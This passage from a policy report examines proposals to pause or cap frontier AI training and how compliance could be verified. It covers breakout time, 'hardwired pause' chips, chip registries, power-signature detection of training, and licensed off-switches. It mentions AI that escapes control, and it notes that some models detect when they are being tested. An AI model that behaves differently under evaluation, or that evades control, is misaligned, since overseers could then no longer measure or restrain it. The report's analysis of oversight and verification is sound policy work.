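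The main reason to think such restrictions could work is that few people can advance this research. Scher and colleagues estimate their number at thousands or tens of thousands, so a government that recruited the best for a secret programme might attract attention. But AI can increasingly do the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to check whether people are using AI models for forbidden work. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, such checks would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every cluster that could run one.

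### A pause built into the chips

The MIRI draft would leave many powerful chips in working order, so a government that seized the monitored sites on its territory could start a forbidden training run immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and write that if states dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much longer to intervene.

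Nuclear negotiators use a similar measure called breakout time, the time a state that stopped complying would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's uranium and enrichment equipment to lengthen its breakout time. *AI Breakout Time* proposes designing an AI pause in the same way. It attributes the United States' withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 to political pressures rather than a fault in the design, but an AI agreement would face political pressures too.

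Breakout time can shrink even if everyone obeys the rules. Suppose a forbidden run takes 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need nine and a half months, but one with a million would need a month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses this problem for AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause by the United States and China. In this plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, stop in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040.

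According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, an agreement lasts only while each country would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Growth in compute shortens that time, so countries need faster or better monitoring as the pause goes on. In the paper's model, cooperation remains possible until about month 32 of the planned five years if the cost of monitoring is halved, and is impossible from the start if the cost is doubled. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, but the problem would affect any pause that lets the stock of chips keep growing.

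A working paper from October 2026 proposes a "hardwired pause" to stop that growth. Its more than two dozen authors come from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of an essay that Mint published in English.

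An ordinary AI chip can both train and run AI models because its owner can load any model and any program onto it. But training changes the model's numbers, while running a finished model only reads them. Designers can therefore make chips that omit or restrict some of the operations needed for training. They can also build one approved model permanently into the circuits.

The start-up Taalas already sells a chip of the second type, the HC1, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Its transistors hold the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody has published an independent test. The owner can't replace the model, but the chip has some memory for small adjustments to the model's behaviour. Chips like this are a poor investment today because developers replace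 their best models so often. Eichengreen and colleagues expect such chips to become more attractive if new frontier models stop arriving.

Chips sold for inference today may not be good enough for a pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort, as a blogger did with Amazon's Inferentia. It estimates that suitable chips are one to four years away.

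Existing chips would have to stay in use until the new ones were ready. Governments would register them and check that nobody was using them for training, then phase them out as production of the new chips increased. The two proposals compare as follows:

| | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Operations in each training run | Production of chips that can train frontier models |
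| Existing chips | Remain in use at monitored sites | Remain in use under monitoring, then retire |
| New chips | Any kind, but only for monitored sites | Only those that run approved models |
| AI research | Members ban work that leads towards superintelligence | Members could allow declared work at international sites |
| Duration | Until superintelligence would be safe, perhaps decades | About ten years, perhaps longer |

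According to the working paper, the pause could last a decade because advancing the frontier would take too much hardware to hide. Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A cheat would have to acquire a similar number and disguise their use for months. Making new chips secretly would be even harder. Each of ASML's lithography machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss.

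Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Krueger co-wrote the working paper and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. Even if he is right, the remaining chips could matter. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 0.1 per cent of that is 20,000. A government that had all of those could pass MIRI's Strict Threshold in a day and a half and repeat Grok 4's training run in two years. But the missing chips would more likely have many owners, none with enough for a large run.

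Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the ten-year estimate. At a threefold improvement each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two after a decade. It would still need 1,000 if progress slowed to about 1.6-fold a year. Retiring the chips would slow research by leaving fewer for experiments. But Barnett's earlier study found that researchers could have used eight H100s to make about half of the innovations it examined. In Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

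### Options that governments could lose

Some developments would make any later cap much harder to enforce. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement.

| How easily governments could reverse it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer reasoning replace large training runs; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases AI that operates on its own |
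| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chips; training across scattered sites becomes practical; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between countries change |
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous model, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Once such a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete its copy, but it couldn't prove to a rival that it had kept no others.

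Controlling training would then no longer be enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to concentrate on inference instead. They would need to monitor even small clusters and find out what the models on them were doing. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. If that counts as substantial help, a cap on training alone is already too late. Scher and colleagues assumed in their 2025 draft that existing models were safe to keep using, and said that models able to automate much of AI research would require stricter controls.

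Longer reasoning weakens a cap on training in another way. A model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer before answering, and that computation doesn't count toward its training total. A model trained within the limit could therefore become dangerous if it were run on enough chips. Barnett notes that if this takes a large cluster, the chips would already be at a monitored site. The cap would fail only if a small cluster were enough.

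In distributed training, a developer spreads one run over many small clusters. One hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if they lost no time sending data to one another, and the chips would cost around $50 million. The MIRI draft counts clusters that work together as one, so the run would be illegal, but someone would still have to detect it. The draft limits the memory in each unmonitored cluster partly to make distributed training harder. Governments could also lower the limit on chips or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

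Barnett's ratings are his own judgements, and some are debatable. He calls a refusal to allow inspections reversible because a government can change its mind, but persuading China or the United States to do so might be harder than improving a monitoring system. His advice to act early does not depend on every rating, though. He argues that it may be impossible to tell when the last opportunity has passed, and that tracking chips now would let governments keep the option open at fairly little cost.

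### The case against a cap

The most direct objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using today's models and have barely begun to find out what they can do. That makes the loss smaller, but a long halt could still delay medical treatments that only stronger models would discover, and some people would die waiting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group wants the growth AI could bring and that avoiding the risks is the way to get it.

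Whether pausing or continuing would do more harm depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues, who consider even that unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand would find it much harder to justify decades without progress. The estimate also affects how long a pause should be. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

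Critics also fear a burst of progress when the pause ends. Even if the world's stock of chips only doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and developers could suddenly use all of it for training. This could make the pause more dangerous than no pause, because developers might jump past several levels of capability that they would otherwise have reached one at a time, with a chance to find problems at each.

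The hardwired pause largely avoids this problem because developers would have fewer training chips at the end than at the beginning. Under the MIRI draft, chips could accumulate at the monitored sites, but the limits on research would keep new algorithms from accumulating too. The agreement's members could also raise the threshold gradually. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success and a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to take over. These safeguards would not help if the agreement collapsed in a crisis and each country rushed to use every chip it had.

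Some people worry more about the power that enforcement would give governments. Officials who track chips and interview scientists could use the same powers against their opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that superintelligence would be worse, since perhaps one to ten people might control it. Their comparison is convincing only if somebody would otherwise build superintelligence and keep control of it. If superintelligence is a long way off, the surveillance would come first and might achieve little.

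The agreement also needs two rivals to accept it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely, but answers that enemies have accepted intrusive checks before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But those inspectors had to count missiles, and a cap on training is harder to maintain because better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same computing power.

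*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares proposals for a moratorium with the long and mostly unsuccessful effort to put atomic energy under international control. An AI cap would share a weakness of the Baruch Plan, because Chinese developers would have to stop while still behind, and American companies would keep the best existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would also require the United States to give up its lead in AI.

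The hardwired pause does not require the two governments to trust each other. Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on the proposal, told Nautilus that the team studied a case in which both governments want to pause if each can confirm that the other is doing so. A government that cheats might gain for a while, but it would lose the benefits of future cooperation if the other side found out. This reasoning is weaker for superintelligence than for most treaties, because a state that expects to win permanently by cheating once has little reason to care what its rival does afterwards.

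Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing was determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause would do limited harm if talks failed quickly. But if Scher and colleagues are right that a lone American pause gains only six months, negotiators would have very little time to write a treaty.

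Political support could change faster than verification technology. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is pessimistic about international restraint but thinks governments might make extraordinary efforts once AI begins to transform the world. Krueger argues that this political change has begun in the United States. He cites surveys in which Americans of all political views favour a pause, and reports that voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centres in November 2026. However, people who oppose a nearby data centre do not necessarily support a treaty with China.

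### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The following month, IFP recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify them.

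After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). Neither announcement set a limit on training or on chips.

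Scher and colleagues expect a full agreement to grow out of smaller steps that build confidence and make each side's work more visible. An incident channel could be one such step. It would let one government warn the other about an AI that had escaped control, but it would not show either government how many chips the other was using. Nautilus notes that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. On 1 December, Lifland was still urging the United States to start negotiating an international slowdown.

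## Checking that limits on compute are kept

A government that accepts a cap on training will want evidence that its rivals are keeping to it. Inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, learn what each large cluster is doing, and look for forbidden research. The difficulty depends largely on how many chips a forbidden training run needs.

### How many chips a secret run needs

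An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹, so

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹)

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run | 145,000 | 145 megawatts |
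| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |

The last column assumes roughly one kilowatt per chip. A run the size of Grok 4's needs as much electricity as a small city and is very hard to hide, but the hardware for a run at the cap that Scher and colleagues propose would fit in three shipping containers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them cap training runs, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest cap would be the easiest to police, but it would allow training runs twice as large as Grok 4's.

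### Finding the chips that already exist

When an agreement began, each government would declare its data centres, and the others would look for any it had left out. Satellites are the most useful tool for this because governments can use them without permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and sheds the heat through large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place because the building is so small. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 it looks like ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

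Electricity records can help inspectors find computing sites if power companies cooperate. Computing sites use a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

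Sales records cover more chips but give less information about where they are. Epoch AI has located sites that hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips in its count, and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a thorough search would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. The unaccounted-for chips more likely have many owners, so a million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

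Insiders might reveal data centres that satellites miss. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An agreement could offer similar rewards for reporting secret data centres, but small sites have fewer employees who might report them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute caps fall, the search for hidden chips will be the first check to become impossible. Even now, they cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-4's but less than Grok 4's. Their 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

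### Following new chips from the factory

Few factories make AI chips, so a registry could list each new chip under a unique number and record where it goes from the factory until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Inspectors could then compare the registry with the chips in each data centre. Seven of the eight proposals include such a registry. If a factory refused to take part, the agreement's members could try to halt its production by denying it equipment.

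Location checks would show whether a chip had left its registered site. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip registered in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, because the delay may come from the network.

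*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain security hardware that could respond to the servers' queries.

The United States may soon require something similar. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. An earlier version, which a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March, did not make tracking technology or remote shut-off compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

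Nvidia has now announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for American audits. Nvidia and other companies had previously called tracking chips untested and possibly infeasible.

These measures would help Washington keep chips out of China, but Beijing would learn nothing from them about the chips in American data centres. The measures would also not cover the chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market. An agreement between the two countries would need a registry that covered both countries' chips and that both could inspect.

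### Learning what a cluster is doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must still find out whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. On-site inspection requires no new technology. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading laboratories. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question staff and examine the machines.

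Choussat and Khoja argue that laboratories already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for. They could also check whether laboratories follow rules unrelated to the size of a run, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised. Inspectors would learn little about a secret laboratory elsewhere, so this plan also depends on counting the chips.

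Electrical measurements can show whether a cluster is training a model without revealing the model itself. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving users produces a much less regular pattern because requests arrive at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The program needs only a meter on the site's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1 per cent of recordings of inference. A site that only served users would therefore set off about three false alarms a day.

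The program is more reliable over a whole day than over five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result. But the power recordings were all simulated. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm, so an alarm would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove a violation.

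Probes that measure the current supplied to each chip can help reveal prohibited training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and often missed training disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson's program learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 periods of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

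With 100,000 chips, that false-alarm rate would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors might ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model. The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out something the chip is allowed to do, the program may raise constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but if somebody has corrupted the recording, the program may miss training without any sign.

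Inspectors could also check a cluster's data traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that they record the time and a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data does. The operator would later have to show that the work it had declared matched this traffic. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

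The developer could save copies of the model's weights at intervals during a declared training run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the run on a computer both sides trust to check whether they get the same result. Ansari says nobody has yet developed a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure.

All these tests rely on training and inference looking different. Ansari warns that the difference may shrink as the two start using similar methods. Even a perfect test for training wouldn't show whether a model was doing forbidden research during inference.

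### Chips that need a licence to run

An agreement could also make chips stop working unless somebody regularly renews their permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Every circuit controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, and works as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner.
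2. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

The random number keeps an owner from reusing a licence. The chip stops by default because an "off" signal might never reach a stolen or hidden chip. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use only about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

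If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, licensed chips would make up eight ninths of the total two years after they went on sale. But most of the older chips would still work, and inspectors would have to monitor them by other means.

Whoever held the keys in a licensing system could shut down AI that a country's hospitals, banks or armed forces relied on. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving this much power to a few chip-producing states, above all the United States.

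Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence, which would also limit the damage if someone stole one key. But if every government had to agree, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing. If only a majority had to agree, that majority could switch off the minority's chips.

### Looking for forbidden research

Research is harder to detect than training because many experiments need little equipment. About half the innovations in Barnett's study could have been made with eight H100s, which draw about as much power as a few electric ovens. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes 28 ways to enforce a ban, though a few are meant to prevent forbidden research rather than detect it.

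Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to find secret projects, and governments already use both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 for reporting financial crime. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors might interview researchers, but lie detectors would add little because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening people.

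Known laboratories are easier to watch than secret ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could require the same at the leading developers. Software could scan a laboratory's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden work. The inspectors would need to be sure that the software scanned all the code and that nobody could fool it.

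Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If models get better while an agreement restricts both computing power and research, someone may be breaking the rules. Such improvements would be a reason to investigate, but weak evidence on their own, because researchers can't predict a model's abilities well and some models detect when they are being tested.

A ban would probably discourage many people from working on frontier AI. The paper's speculative estimate is that such work would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. It also warns that automated research would make secret projects much harder to find, since they would need little more than chips and a copy of the right model.

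### What is ready and what needs years of work

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related measures by how ready they are. These are the ones most relevant to a cap, some of them in more than one form:

| Rating | Meaning | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | On-site inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' records, analysis of trade data, and telling training from other work where the operator cooperates |
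| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers, and detecting training when the operator tries to hide it |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation counters on chips, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches, and licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Joint approval of each training run by several governments' keys, and limits on communication built into chips |

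These ratings come from one researcher, Ansari, who reviewed published work in April 2026 and found no figures for how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. The two Kimpson papers have since provided some, but only from simulations and a single chip.

The measures that would help a treaty most are mostly the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop counters that record how many operations a chip has done, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

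*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose devices there. Using these devices may be faster because governments wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of AI chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that researchers are developing pilot systems, though Amodo supplies such equipment and so has an interest in the systems' success. *If you can't trust then verify*, which presents one design for checks inside data centres, says that many parts still need extensive work.

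With today's methods, governments could probably detect most unconcealed sites above 10 megawatts, and inspectors could monitor the large clusters they were allowed to enter. Nobody can yet show that a country has no hidden cluster of a few hundred chips. A cap near 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be much easier to verify than one at 10²⁴.

### What depends on consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. A country can use satellites and intelligence agencies to watch another with little or no help from it. Inspections need the watched country's approval, and checks built into hardware need rules about what chips contain. A rival could therefore look for large data centres without asking, but it would usually need permission to check what the chips inside were doing.

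Companies would object to showing competitors their methods. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspections would change less than people think, because governments can already steal most of these secrets by hacking companies or bribing their staff. But theft takes time and can fail, while an inspector with access to the code could read it immediately. American companies would have more to lose because they are ahead. A power meter reveals much less, so governments might accept meters everywhere and send inspectors only after an alarm, but they would then have weaker evidence about what each cluster was doing.

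The public would have reasons to object too. Cloud companies' records of who uses computing power, and how much, could expose private or politically sensitive work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that governments could misuse many of its measures, but says whistleblower programmes carry little of that risk.

Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that country may not refuse, but no member has used this right. Governments might let inspectors count chips at a military site or place a meter outside it without showing them the work, but the meter's readings wouldn't show whether a military model was permitted or forbidden. If an agreement exempted such sites altogether, as Euratom's rules do for nuclear material used in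 defence, a single base with 29,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.
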